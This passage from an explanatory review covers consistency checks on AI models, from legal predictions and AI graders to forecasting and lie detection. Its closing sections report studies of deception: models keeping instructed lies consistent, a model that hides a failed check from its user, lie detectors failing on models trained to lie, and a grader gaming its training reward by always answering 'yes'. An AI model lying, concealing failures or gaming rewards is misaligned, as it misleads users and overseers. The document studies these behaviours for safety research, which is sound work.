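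A rule about direction also doesn't specify how much a factor should count. Criminal records depend partly on where the police patrol, so two people who behaved identically can have different records. A model that gives far too much weight to prior convictions treats the person with the longer record unfairly, but it still passes the check because it never favours the longer record.

The team also concludes from the violations that a model which is inconsistent in this way "fails to robustly encode human values". The bail results alone don't establish this. GPT-3.5-turbo also confused events with their opposites in the forecasting experiment, and a similar reasoning error could produce a few reversed bail decisions in a model that otherwise treats crimes as reasons against release.

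### Contract questions in four layouts

More recent models still change their legal answers when only the form of the request changes. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, and Jev, a system that answers multiple-choice questions about a document. The task was to say whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. A statement might concern the right to copy confidential information. Unlike bail decisions, these questions have an answer key, which comes from an existing dataset, ContractNLI.

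The testers chose one statement for each of 30 contracts and asked about it in four layouts. They showed the statement alone, showed it among 17 statements but asked only about that one, asked about all 17 with the chosen statement first, or asked about all 17 with it last. The contract and the statement stayed the same, so the correct answer did too. Each system answered three times per layout, or twelve times per contract.

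Overall accuracy did not reflect many of the changes. One small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, gave 68 correct answers out of 90 both when it saw the statement alone and when it saw all 17, but nine of its answers differed between the two conditions. Four changed from wrong to right, four from right to wrong, and one from one wrong answer to another.

A follow-up with four of the systems tested how much of the variation was due to chance. When the testers sent Claude Sonnet 5 the same request twelve times, it gave the same answer every time for 29 of the 30 statements. When they varied the layout, the number fell to 23. This is a drop of 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 37), so the layout very probably affects this model's answers, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

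The four systems then answered questions about the remaining 93 contracts:

| System | Same answer all twelve times | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84 of 93 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 of 93 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 of 93 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 of 93 | 89% |

Jev was the most consistent system, but its consistent answers were the least likely to be correct. On 17 contracts it gave the same wrong answer all twelve times, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so on six. GPT-6 Astra showed the same pattern in the first round, the only one it took part in. It answered 28 of 30 questions consistently, more than most systems, but six of those answers were wrong, the most of any system in that round.

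Zhang and colleagues asked models about contracts rather than verdicts, and changed the layout of their requests while keeping the wording the same. They found that current models can be sensitive to how a request is arranged. They did not test whether rewording a fact would still flip predictions as often as it did with LEGAL-BERT.

### Edits that should change the verdict

A model that gives everyone the same verdict passes both the paraphrase check and the bail check. Detecting such a model requires a check in which the correct answer must change. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, ran such a check on Chinese criminal cases.

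Legal collaborators on the study edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the severity of an injury, the quantity of a drug or the amount of money involved. Chinese criminal law ties many sentences to such thresholds. In one case, a man pushed his neighbour during a dispute over drainage pipes and broke the neighbour's leg. Forensic examiners classed the injury as minor, which carries up to three years in prison. A serious injury carries three to ten years. If an edit changed "minor" to "serious", a model that follows the law should predict a longer sentence.

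This test requires the decision to move in the right direction, whereas the bail rule only requires that it not move in the wrong one. The tester therefore needs more legal knowledge, enough to be sure that the edited fact affects the outcome.

The researchers tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model: the original, one trained on examples of step-by-step legal reasoning, and one with additional training that rewarded correct verdicts and agreement between facts, statutes, charges and sentences. The table compares their accuracy on ordinary cases with the share of edited cases in which the cited statute, the charge or the sentence moved in the expected direction. The accuracy score, F1, combines the share of predicted charges that are correct with the share of correct charges that the model finds, and its maximum is 1.

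| Version | F1 for charges | Moved as expected after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Trained on examples | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Additional training | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The version trained on examples usually predicts the right charge, but in 39% of the edited cases it didn't respond correctly to a fact that should have changed the outcome. A model can therefore be accurate on ordinary cases while relying too little on the facts that justify the verdict. It can learn, for example, that fights between neighbours usually end in short sentences, and be right most of the time without giving enough weight to the injury.

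The measure is also lenient, because a case counts as a success if any one of the three outputs moves correctly. Even so, the best version failed in about 85 of the 500 cases. With this many cases, chance can't explain the differences between the versions. But the study didn't test larger models, so its rates are weak evidence about the best models available.

A larger model wrote the step-by-step reasoning in the training examples after seeing the real verdict, so it could easily start from the answer and justify it backwards. Kang and colleagues therefore instructed it to work forwards from the facts. When they repeated the training with examples that stated the answer first, the final version's predictions changed as expected in only 60% of the edited cases, compared with 83% before. Its score for predicting sentences fell much less, from 0.551 to 0.522, so ordinary accuracy barely showed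 the fault in the training that the edited cases revealed.

### How consistent are human judges?

A court considering using a model would want to compare the model's inconsistency with that of judges. The clearest test of judges would be to give several of them the same file. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) calls this impractical, partly because judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that their rulings are inconsistent. Zambrano instead looks for indirect evidence in 18,937 French appeal-court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors for judges to consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but doesn't rank them.

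Zambrano trained some models on the past rulings of a single judge and others on rulings by many judges. The best single-judge models predicted that judge's decisions with an F1 score of 0.93. A model trained on many judges reached 0.83, although it had 20 to 100 times as many examples. The patterns in one judge's rulings didn't transfer to other judges.

This is fair evidence that the outcome depends partly on who decides, but it doesn't measure how often two judges would disagree about the same family. The 0.93 figure is for the most predictable judges, and a judge can be predictable by nearly always choosing the same parent. Overall, 67% of the rulings placed the child with the mother. Judges in different regions may also see different kinds of families. Pau's appeal court ordered shared residence in 20% of rulings and Montpellier's in 5%, but the totals don't show whether the judges or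 the families account for the gap.

Disagreement between judges is also different from the inconsistency that the bail experiment measured. A strict judge and a lenient judge can each follow the ordering rule perfectly. If a court assigns suspects to them at random, some people with worse records will still get bail while others with better records stay in jail. A single model deciding every case would remove this source of unfairness but add its own violations. Researchers would have to give judges and the model the same altered records to find out which problem is greater.

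## AI models that grade other models

A tester can give an AI model the same case hundreds of times, while courts can't easily give the same case to several judges. Many models now act as judges, mostly of other models' answers. Developers use these *graders* because human reviewers are slow and expensive. A grader can compare chatbots for a leaderboard, supply the reward used to train a new model, or pick the best of several draft answers.

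Results that depend on an unreliable grader are unreliable too, so someone has to evaluate the grader. The usual method is to compare its verdicts with people's, but people disagree with each other. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a human agreement rate of only 63% for MT-Bench, a well-known set of comparisons between chatbot answers. A second model could grade the first grader, but then someone has to evaluate the second model. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) calls this the problem of "infinite monitoring chains".

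The same paper points out that the task gets simpler along the chain. A chatbot can write anything, but its grader often has only three options: A is better, B is better, or they tie. Answers this simple are easy to check for consistency.

### Swapping the order of two answers

The order in which a grader reads two answers doesn't change which one is better. If the grader prefers answer A in one order and answer B in the other, at least one of those verdicts is wrong.

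Feng and colleagues built a test suite called SAGE on this rule, without using human verdicts. It has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question, and the grader judges every pair in both orders. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality.

In a preliminary test on 1,120 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25% of pairs, a small Qwen model on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. A grader that chose among the three verdicts at random would be inconsistent on about 67%, and one that always chose the first answer would be inconsistent on every pair. Llama's rate suggests a bias towards one position, not just random variation.

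Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the best of the 13 models in the main test, were still inconsistent in nearly a quarter of hard cases. Across all graders, inconsistency was roughly three times as high when the answers were closer in quality. Feng and colleagues attribute part of the inconsistency to graders applying different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When graders first wrote down their criteria, order-swap inconsistency fell by 16%. Human graders also gave inconsistent verdicts, on 33% of pairs in complex tasks.

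### Preferences that don't form a ranking

If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. SAGE tests this by finding the fewest verdicts one would have to change to get a single ranking of the six answers, with ties allowed.

When a grader can declare ties, failing this check doesn't always mean that its verdicts are inconsistent. Suppose three essays deserve 70, 72 and 74 points, and a grader declares a tie whenever the difference is below 3 points. It will call the first two equal and the last two equal, but prefer the third to the first. These verdicts contradict each other if a tie means exactly equal quality, but they are all reasonable if it means "too close to call".

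Most of the violations that researchers find involve ties rather than full circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that most transitivity failures come from ties. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six small models on two collections of texts and found practically no full circles. SAGE counts the tie cases as contradictions, so its ranking score partly measures how often a grader declares a tie.

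*TrustJudge* also describes how a grader may give one answer a higher score when it rates each answer separately, but choose the other when it compares them directly.

A more accurate grader can have less consistent preferences. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), graders that reasoned step by step before comparing answers were more accurate than graders that didn't, but violated transitivity more often.

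### Whether consistent graders are more accurate

Graders that were more consistent on SAGE's order-swap test also tended to be more accurate on two benchmarks with answer keys. The rank correlation was 0.80 for LLMBar and 0.89 for RewardBench 2. Some of SAGE's questions come from RewardBench 2, so the second comparison is not fully independent.

Brocai and Becker argue that overall consistency is a poor way to choose a grader, because most inconsistencies occur on close pairs, where mistakes matter least. They use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning comparisons into a ranking. Each text i has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that it beats text j is:

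Pr(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^-(θᵢ - θⱼ))

The stronger text wins about 55% of comparisons when the gap is 0.2 and about 95% when the gap is 3, so a verdict for the weaker text is unsurprising in the first case but strong evidence of a mistake in the second. Reversing a verdict changes the log of its probability by exactly the gap, so a reversal counts 15 times as much in the second case as in the first.

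They compared the graders' rankings with human rankings of 200 school texts by ease of understanding and of 200 student essays by quality. These are the results for the school texts, with the closest and most distant quarters of pairs shown separately:

| Grader | Consistent, all pairs | Consistent, close pairs | Consistent, distant pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
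| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma 3 4B contradicted itself on 78% of pairs but ranked the texts almost as well as GPT-5.4-nano. Over both collections, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs and at 0.56 with consistency on all pairs.

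The second figure doesn't refute the SAGE result, because it rests on only twelve data points from six models. Even if the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.86, which includes SAGE's 0.80. The high correlation for distant pairs is stronger evidence. But Brocai and Becker used human rankings to identify the distant pairs, and a tester without ground truth doesn't have such rankings. SAGE's easy version offers a partial substitute, since answers from a strong and a weak model will usually differ a lot in quality.

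How much close pairs matter also depends on how the grader is used. A developer who trains a model on its own best answers needs a grader that can choose between similar texts. A leaderboard of models that perform almost equally well needs one too, as Brocai and Becker acknowledge.

### Whole lists and single rules

Graders also decide whether an answer follows a list of rules. An answer fails if it breaks any rule on the list and passes otherwise, so a grader should reach the same overall verdict whether it judges the whole list at once or each rule separately.

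Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested this on six models with 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how the company's models should behave. The possible verdicts were "yes", "unsure" and "no", with values of 1, ½ and 0. If Y is the verdict on the whole list and Y₁, Y₂, … are the verdicts on single rules, consistency requires:

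Y = max(Y₁, Y₂, …)

With two rules, the verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, depending on the model. With all 57, they conflicted in 40% to 80%.

In one conversation, a parent asks whether it is safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep, and the AI's answer gives typical doses and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged the answer for breaking the rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but flagged no violation when it checked the whole list of rules, which includes the same one.

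When the graders judged each rule and then the whole list in a single reply, the final verdict nearly always followed from the others. The difference comes from how they judge a rule when it appears alongside others. For 65% to 79% of the rules, the rate at which they found violations changed significantly, almost always downwards. All six graders became more lenient about the rule that a model must not pursue its own objectives.

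Liao and colleagues describe this as leniency towards rules in a list, but the graders may instead be too strict about single rules. Suppose a grader wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time, independently for each rule. It would then fault about 4% of flawless answers with two rules and 68% with 57. The researchers show that random variation isn't the main cause, since taking the majority verdict of five runs gave similar conflict rates. But a grader can also be consistently too strict, for example by always finding that a plain factual answer breaks the rule "Be creative". Many of the largest changes were on style rules like this.

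Strictness about style can't fully explain the inconsistency. The researchers also ran a version of the test that kept the Model Spec's ranking of rules and counted missed violations only for the top-ranked rules, which include the ban on encouraging self-harm. Every grader was still inconsistent in at least 20% of conversations.

People can also disagree about whether a rule should always mean the same thing alone and in a list. Lawyers read a statute as a whole, and one provision can limit another. Failing the check proves a mistake only if the rules in the list cannot change one another's meaning.

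### Prompting, training and rewriting the rules

Liao and colleagues first tried to reduce the conflicts with better prompts. In the basic prompt, they asked the grader only whether the answer broke any rule. In the second, they told it to consider every rule first, and in the third, they required a written verdict on each rule. The table shows how often the whole-list verdict conflicted with the separate ones.

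| Grader | Basic prompt | Told to consider each rule | Required to write each verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 75% | 72% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72% | 66% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63% | 51% | 47% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 44% | 38% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59% | 58% | 62% |

Requiring written verdicts helped three models, made two worse and left Gemma unchanged. Telling graders to consider each rule never made them significantly worse, but most of the gains were small.

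Training worked better, reducing conflicts on new conversations from 71% to 38%. The researchers rewarded Gemma when its whole-list verdict matched the one implied by its earlier judgments of single rules. As intended, the model changed 36% of its whole-list verdicts but only 4% of its single-rule verdicts.

This made Gemma more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, because the training treated the single-rule verdicts as correct. The researchers say training in the opposite direction would be equally valid. The same method also made a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, much more consistent, but only because it answered "yes" to the whole list almost every time. A grader that judges 57 rules separately will usually report at least one violation, so it can get most of the reward by always answering "yes" to the whole list, without reading the conversation.

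Finally, they rewrote the rules instead of changing the grader. In their program, RuleForge, one AI agent looks for conversations on which different readings of the rules lead to different verdicts, and another revises the rules to remove the ambiguity. Two revised lists resolved the conflict in 18% and 21% of conversations and created a new conflict in about 4%. Both lists had new rules about which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. Such changes may alter what the rules require as well as clarify them, and the researchers say people should review every revised list.

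### What disagreement between graders proves

Comparing several graders can put a limit on their accuracy. Suppose two graders answer yes or no about the same items and disagree on a share d of them. Whenever they disagree, exactly one is wrong. When they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and b is the share of items on which both are wrong, then:

e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b

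When two graders disagree on an item, at least one of them is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the share of items they disagree on. If they disagree on 20% of items, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so they can't both be more than 90% accurate. One of them could still be perfect, with the other right 80% of the time. With more than two possible verdicts, both graders can be wrong when they disagree, but that only adds errors, so the limit still holds.

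The same calculation works for one grader that judges the same items in two ways. If GPT-5 gives inconsistent verdicts on a quarter of hard pairs when the order changes, its average accuracy over the two orders can't exceed 87.5%. Gemma's two ways of applying the 57 rules conflict in 72% of conversations, so their average accuracy is at most 64%, assuming each conversation has a correct verdict.

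Corrada-Emmanuel generalises this to any number of graders and possible verdicts. The tester sets a minimum accuracy for each type of item, then searches for an answer key under which every grader would meet those minimums. If no such key exists, at least one grader is below a minimum. The method can work using only how often each grader gave each verdict.

The paper's example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, judged by GPT-4 and by a panel of the benchmark's creators:

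| Grader | A is better | B is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose the standard is that each grader must be right on more than two-thirds of the pairs in each category (A better, B better or tied). GPT-4 chose A only four times, so the answer key can have at most five pairs in which A is better. With six, GPT-4 could be right on at most four, which is not more than two-thirds. By the same reasoning, GPT-4's three tie verdicts allow at most four ties in the key, and the panel's ten choices of B allow at most 14 pairs in which B is better. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 pairs, so at least one grader misses the standard whatever the correct answers are.

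Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any standard above 46% would set off the alarm, but this appears to be wrong. If A is better in 6 pairs and B in 15, with 4 ties, both graders can be right on at least two-thirds of every category. The counts therefore justify an alarm only for standards above about 67%.

The paper compares these alarms to smoke alarms, which signal a problem without showing its cause or how to fix it. The consistency alarms also can't detect graders that agree but are wrong. They can't establish that a correct answer key exists, which is uncertain when graders judge matters of taste. An alarm shows only that no answer key would let all the graders meet the standard.

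Corrada-Emmanuel suggests applying the same test to people. Researchers who build an answer key from experts' verdicts should report how accurate those experts could be, given how often they disagree. Corrada-Emmanuel gives an agreement rate of about 80% for MT-Bench's human experts, and two experts who agree 80% of the time can't both be more than 90% accurate. At the 63% agreement rate that Feng and colleagues cite, the limit would be 81.5%. The two agreement rates probably differ because ties are counted differently.

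### Models that check their own work

Many automated systems use the same model to produce work and to grade it. For example, a coding program may write a change and then review it. This works only if the model applies the same standards when it reviews as when it writes.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model to produce something with a certain property, then asked the same model in a separate prompt whether the result had it. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, then solve the new question. In another, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example of a concept and listed its attributes, but later said that the example did not have all of them.

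The study covers 491 concepts and 3,951 such tests. Because some tests are easier to pass by luck, the researchers adjusted the scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If C is the rate of agreement and p the rate expected by chance, the adjusted score is:

(C - p) / (1 - p)

Models scored 0.89 on average when judging whether their own example of a concept was valid, but only 0.60 on a test that asked them to list several examples.

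The researchers then compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for performance on a medical exam. An increase of 0.3 in the consistency score went with about 40% higher odds of repeating a mistake, enough to raise a 50% chance to 58%. The 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure is wide, from about 51% to 66%.

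The evidence is weaker than the 440 combinations of model and concept in the analysis might suggest. The link appears when different models are compared, but a given model wasn't significantly more likely to repeat mistakes on the concepts it handled most consistently. The result therefore rests mainly on a comparison of ten models, which also differ in many other ways. The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out one test, on answers supported by incomplete reasoning.

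A tendency to approve could explain at least part of the pattern. A model that answers "yes" whenever it's asked whether a text meets a requirement will often agree with its own earlier work, and it may also miss errors or omissions in a medical answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistent use of concepts. Approving doesn't help a grader in the same way on the order-swap check, because it has to choose between two answers. This may be one reason consistency went with higher accuracy in SAGE but with more mistakes here.

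## What a failed check shows

A single violation of a hard check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which one or how many. When violations overlap, a tester can often show that several answers must be wrong. When the answers are numbers, the tester can also calculate how large the error must be.

### Counting the answers that must be wrong

Suppose two models forecast how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by five different years:

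| | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8,000 | 8,900 | 8,600 | 8,300 | 9,200 |
| Model B | 9,500 | 8,300 | 8,600 | 8,900 | 9,200 |

The number can't fall, so each pair of forecasts in which the later year has the lower number is a violation. Model A has three violations, because its forecasts for 2030, 2032 and 2034 all contradict one another. At most one of those three can be right, so at least two are wrong. Model B has four violations, but all of them involve its forecast for 2028. If that forecast is wrong, the other four may all be right. Model B has more violations than Model A, but fewer of its answers have to be wrong.

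Every violation contains at least one wrong answer, so the minimum number of errors is the size of the smallest group of answers that includes at least one from each violation. For a quantity that can't fall, this minimum equals the total number of forecasts minus the length of the longest selection that never falls when read in date order. Model A's longest selection has three forecasts (8,000, 8,300 and 9,200) and Model B's has four, so Model A made at least two errors and Model B at least one. With many answers and many kinds of rule, the exact minimum can be very hard to compute, but counting violations that share no answers gives a quick lower limit. Ten such violations require at least ten errors. The limit on the accuracy of two disagreeing graders comes from the same kind of count.

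Model B's forecast for 2028 may be right even though it appears in every violation. If each forecast had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an error in the 2028 forecast alone would be 729 times as likely as errors in all of the other four but not in 2028. But errors often have a common cause. If the model used an outdated total for the last four dates, those four forecasts could all be too low and the one for 2028 could be right.

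### How large the error must be

Suppose two answers, a and b, should be equal. Whatever the true answer t is, the distances from t to the two answers add up to at least the distance between them:

|a - t| + |b - t| ≥ |a - b|

If two answers that should be equal differ by d, their errors add up to at least d, so at least one error is d/2 or more. A gap of 0.5 between two chess scores therefore means that at least one is off by 0.25 or more. When rotating the board changed White's estimated chance of winning from 1% to 71%, at least one estimate was off by 35 percentage points or more. The larger error equals this minimum only if the truth lies exactly halfway between the two answers.

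The more answers a rule involves, the smaller the error that a given gap guarantees. Forecasts of 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its negation add up to 1.2 instead of 1, a gap of 0.2, so at least one of them is off by at least 0.1. The and-or rule, Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B), involves four forecasts. If its two sides differ by 0.2, the error may be spread over all four, so we can only conclude that at least one is off by at least 0.05.

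### A repair that always lowers the total error

The betting measures use the fact that inconsistent forecasts lose money whatever happens. Similarly, for any inconsistent forecasts, there are consistent ones with a lower total squared error whatever happens. For example, a model might forecast 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its negation. If the event happens, the squared errors are 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, for a total of 0.52. If it doesn't happen, the two errors swap places and the total is still 0.52. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 have a lower total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases.

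The gain follows from a short calculation. Let a and b be the two forecasts and c = a + b - 1 the amount by which they exceed 1. The repair subtracts c/2 from each. If the event happens, the change in the total squared error is:

(1 - a + c/2)² + (b - c/2)² - (1 - a)² - b² = -c²/2

The result is the same if the event doesn't happen. Here c is 0.2, so the total falls by 0.02. De Finetti proved that for any finite collection of events, incoherent forecasts can be replaced with coherent ones that do better in every outcome.

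As with corrections based on betting, the guarantee covers the pair of forecasts but not each one separately. If the event happens, the squared error of the forecast for the event rises from 0.16 to 0.25, while that of the forecast for its negation falls from 0.36 to 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast for the negation gets worse instead. A user who reads only one forecast may therefore be worse off after the repair, and can't know this beforehand.

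The World Cup forecasts, 50% for Argentina winning the cup and 40% for surviving the group stage, become 45% and 45% after a similar repair. These are the total squared errors:

| Outcome for Argentina | 50% and 40% | 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Goes out in the group stage | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Survives it but doesn't win the cup | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Wins the cup | 0.610 | 0.605 |

Argentina lost the final, so the repair would have improved both forecasts and lowered the total by 0.105. Only 0.005 of that reduction was guaranteed. The repair removes the contradiction without adding any knowledge of football, and the repaired forecasts are still poor. A strong team's chance of surviving the group stage is far higher than 45%.

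### Finding the cause

Violations have different causes, which call for different remedies. A tester can do more than inspect the answers:

| Possible cause | What the tester can try |
|---|---|
| The rule doesn't hold | Look for circumstances in which all the answers would be right |
| A misread question | Ask for the same thing in simpler words, or use a question with a known answer |
| Randomness | Repeat the identical question many times |
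| Too little search | Allow more computation |
| Faulty reasoning | Compare the arguments for the conflicting answers and check where they part |
| Dishonesty | Keep the question the same but change what the model could gain by lying |

**The rule may not hold.** Fluri and colleagues point out that a forecast can influence the event it is about. Suppose people trust a model so much that a 90% forecast of a bank's failure makes depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If the forecast had been 5%, they would have left their money there and the bank would have survived. Two copies of the model could give these two forecasts, and each would be reasonable if it were the one the public saw. A check that requires equal answers would report an error, although the question has more than one good answer. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't account for this.

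**A misread question.** GPT-3.5's confusion of events with their opposites was an early example, but newer models also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

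These models had just answered the original question correctly, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failure. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of several open models and found that "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative of the same kind, such as Paris. The weakening may not be enough when the original answer has strong support, so the models repeated it more often when they were more confident of it. People seldom ask what is *not* the capital of a country, so these rates may not apply to ordinary forecasting questions.

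**Randomness.** Repeating a question shows how much the answers vary by chance. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, collecting ten answers to each question. Each pair compared two things in opposite orders, such as which of two films came out later. The researchers counted a pair as contradictory only if the share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the errors matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on that kind of question.

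GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this way on 13.49% of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only two pairs (0.04%) when it reasoned at length before answering. The researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, and an average of 76% of the contradictory pairs still met the criteria. Chance therefore explains some of these models' contradictions, but not most of them.

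**Too little search.** If a contradiction disappears when a chess engine searches longer, shallow search was probably the cause. The same test is less reliable for language models. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's limit for reasoning from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens (pieces of words), its rate of contradictions rose slightly. The model reasoned for longer and made up grounds for a "yes" or "no" on some questions it had declined to answer under the lower limit for lack of information.

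**Faulty reasoning.** Comparing a model's two written arguments can show where they diverge. Sometimes a model gave one release date for a film in answering the first question and a different date in answering the second, or reasoned identically both times but forgot to reverse the final answer. The cause may still not be clear from the written arguments. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" 198 times out of 200 when asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It argued correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked the reverse question, it answered "no" 126 times out of 200. In one of those answers, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

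Either argument could look sensible to someone who read only that one. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model leans towards an answer before reasoning, then finds an argument for it. Their measurements of some models' internal states partly support this. They also mention that the two wordings might instead cause the model to recall different facts. A tester who reads the explanations may therefore find the step that changed without learning why.

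### Inconsistency as a sign of lying

A dishonest answer can contradict an honest one, and Fluri and colleagues hope consistency checks will help detect lies. They assume that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. In their online summary, they say that GPT-4's violations almost certainly came from flaws in its knowledge and reasoning, not lies. But they expect honest mistakes to become rarer as models improve, which would make the remaining violations a better sign of lying.

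This depends on two rates. If honest mistakes cause M violations and lies cause L, the share due to lies is:

L / (L + M)

Suppose that in 1,000 sets of answers, honest mistakes cause 100 violations and lies cause two. A violation then has about a 2% chance of coming from a lie. If a better model's honest mistakes cause only five violations per 1,000 sets while its lies still cause two, the chance rises to about 29%. But if the better model also lies more consistently, so that its lies cause only one violation per 10,000 sets, the chance falls back to about 2%. The conjecture therefore requires violations from honest mistakes to decline faster than violations from lies.

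The evidence that honest mistakes are becoming less common is mixed. The strongest models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested contradicted themselves much less than the weakest, but newer models weren't always better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning contradicted itself at a rate of 1.84%, compared with 0.45% for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, although the two were about equally accurate. The results on negation show that honest contradictions are still common in some 2026 models. Anthropic researchers concluded that advanced systems will tend to fail unpredictably rather than pursue a coherent wrong goal, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, which urges closer scrutiny of this claim. If the researchers are right, honest mistakes will continue to cause many violations on hard tasks, where testers most need consistency checks.

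Some models can already keep a lie consistent. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), researchers instructed models to deceive and then asked a follow-up question. OpenAI's o1 deceived on 383 of 543 questions that it could answer correctly. It continued the deception in 349 of the follow-ups, and 263 of those answers were consistent with the original lie, which is about 69% of the 383. The figure was 64% for GPT-4o under the same kind of instruction, but only 4% for a Gemini model that received the instruction in the user's message. The models and set-ups differ too much to establish a trend, and asking more than one follow-up question might expose more lies.

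**Contradictions that look like lies.** Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, used inconsistency as one of two signs of deception. They gave 16 models lists of who can contact whom among 3 to 80 invented people, and asked whether one person could reach another through the others. In some lists a link was missing, so the correct answer was "no". A shorter follow-up question depended on the same missing link. Their basic measure of "deceptive behavior" is:

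Pr(long question answered wrongly and short question answered correctly)

Wu and colleagues also measured whether a model leaned in one direction, for example by claiming connections that didn't exist. A model that is only guessing should contradict itself without leaning either way, and one with a fixed false belief should lean but stay consistent. The researchers therefore regard a high score on both measures as strong evidence of deception. In most models, both scores rose as the lists got longer.

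A shortcut could produce the same pattern without any deception. A model that loses track of a long list may answer as if the chain were complete, because nearly every link is there, yet detect the gap in a shorter question. It would then contradict itself and lean towards "yes". The contradictions appeared with lists of 20 people in several stronger models and with only five in phi-4, a weaker one, as one would expect if limited ability were the cause. Wu and colleagues accept that inconsistency alone can't distinguish deception from limited ability, but their second measure doesn't fully distinguish them either.

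*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a contradiction between a model's reasoning and its final answer as deception only if other evidence indicates deliberate misrepresentation and the answer would give someone an important false belief. One example is a model that writes in its reasoning that a required check failed and that it should hide this, then tells the user that the check succeeded.

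**Lies that come from training.** In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. One was a language model that read the suspect model's reasoning and answer. Another used the suspect model's responses to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The other two were probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5.

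When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, which fits the idea that lies become easier to detect as models become more capable. But three of them did much worse on models that had learned to lie through training. The median score for the unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50, and the medians for the two probes fell from 0.85 to 0.52 and from 0.81 to 0.65. The fourth detector, which read the models' reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

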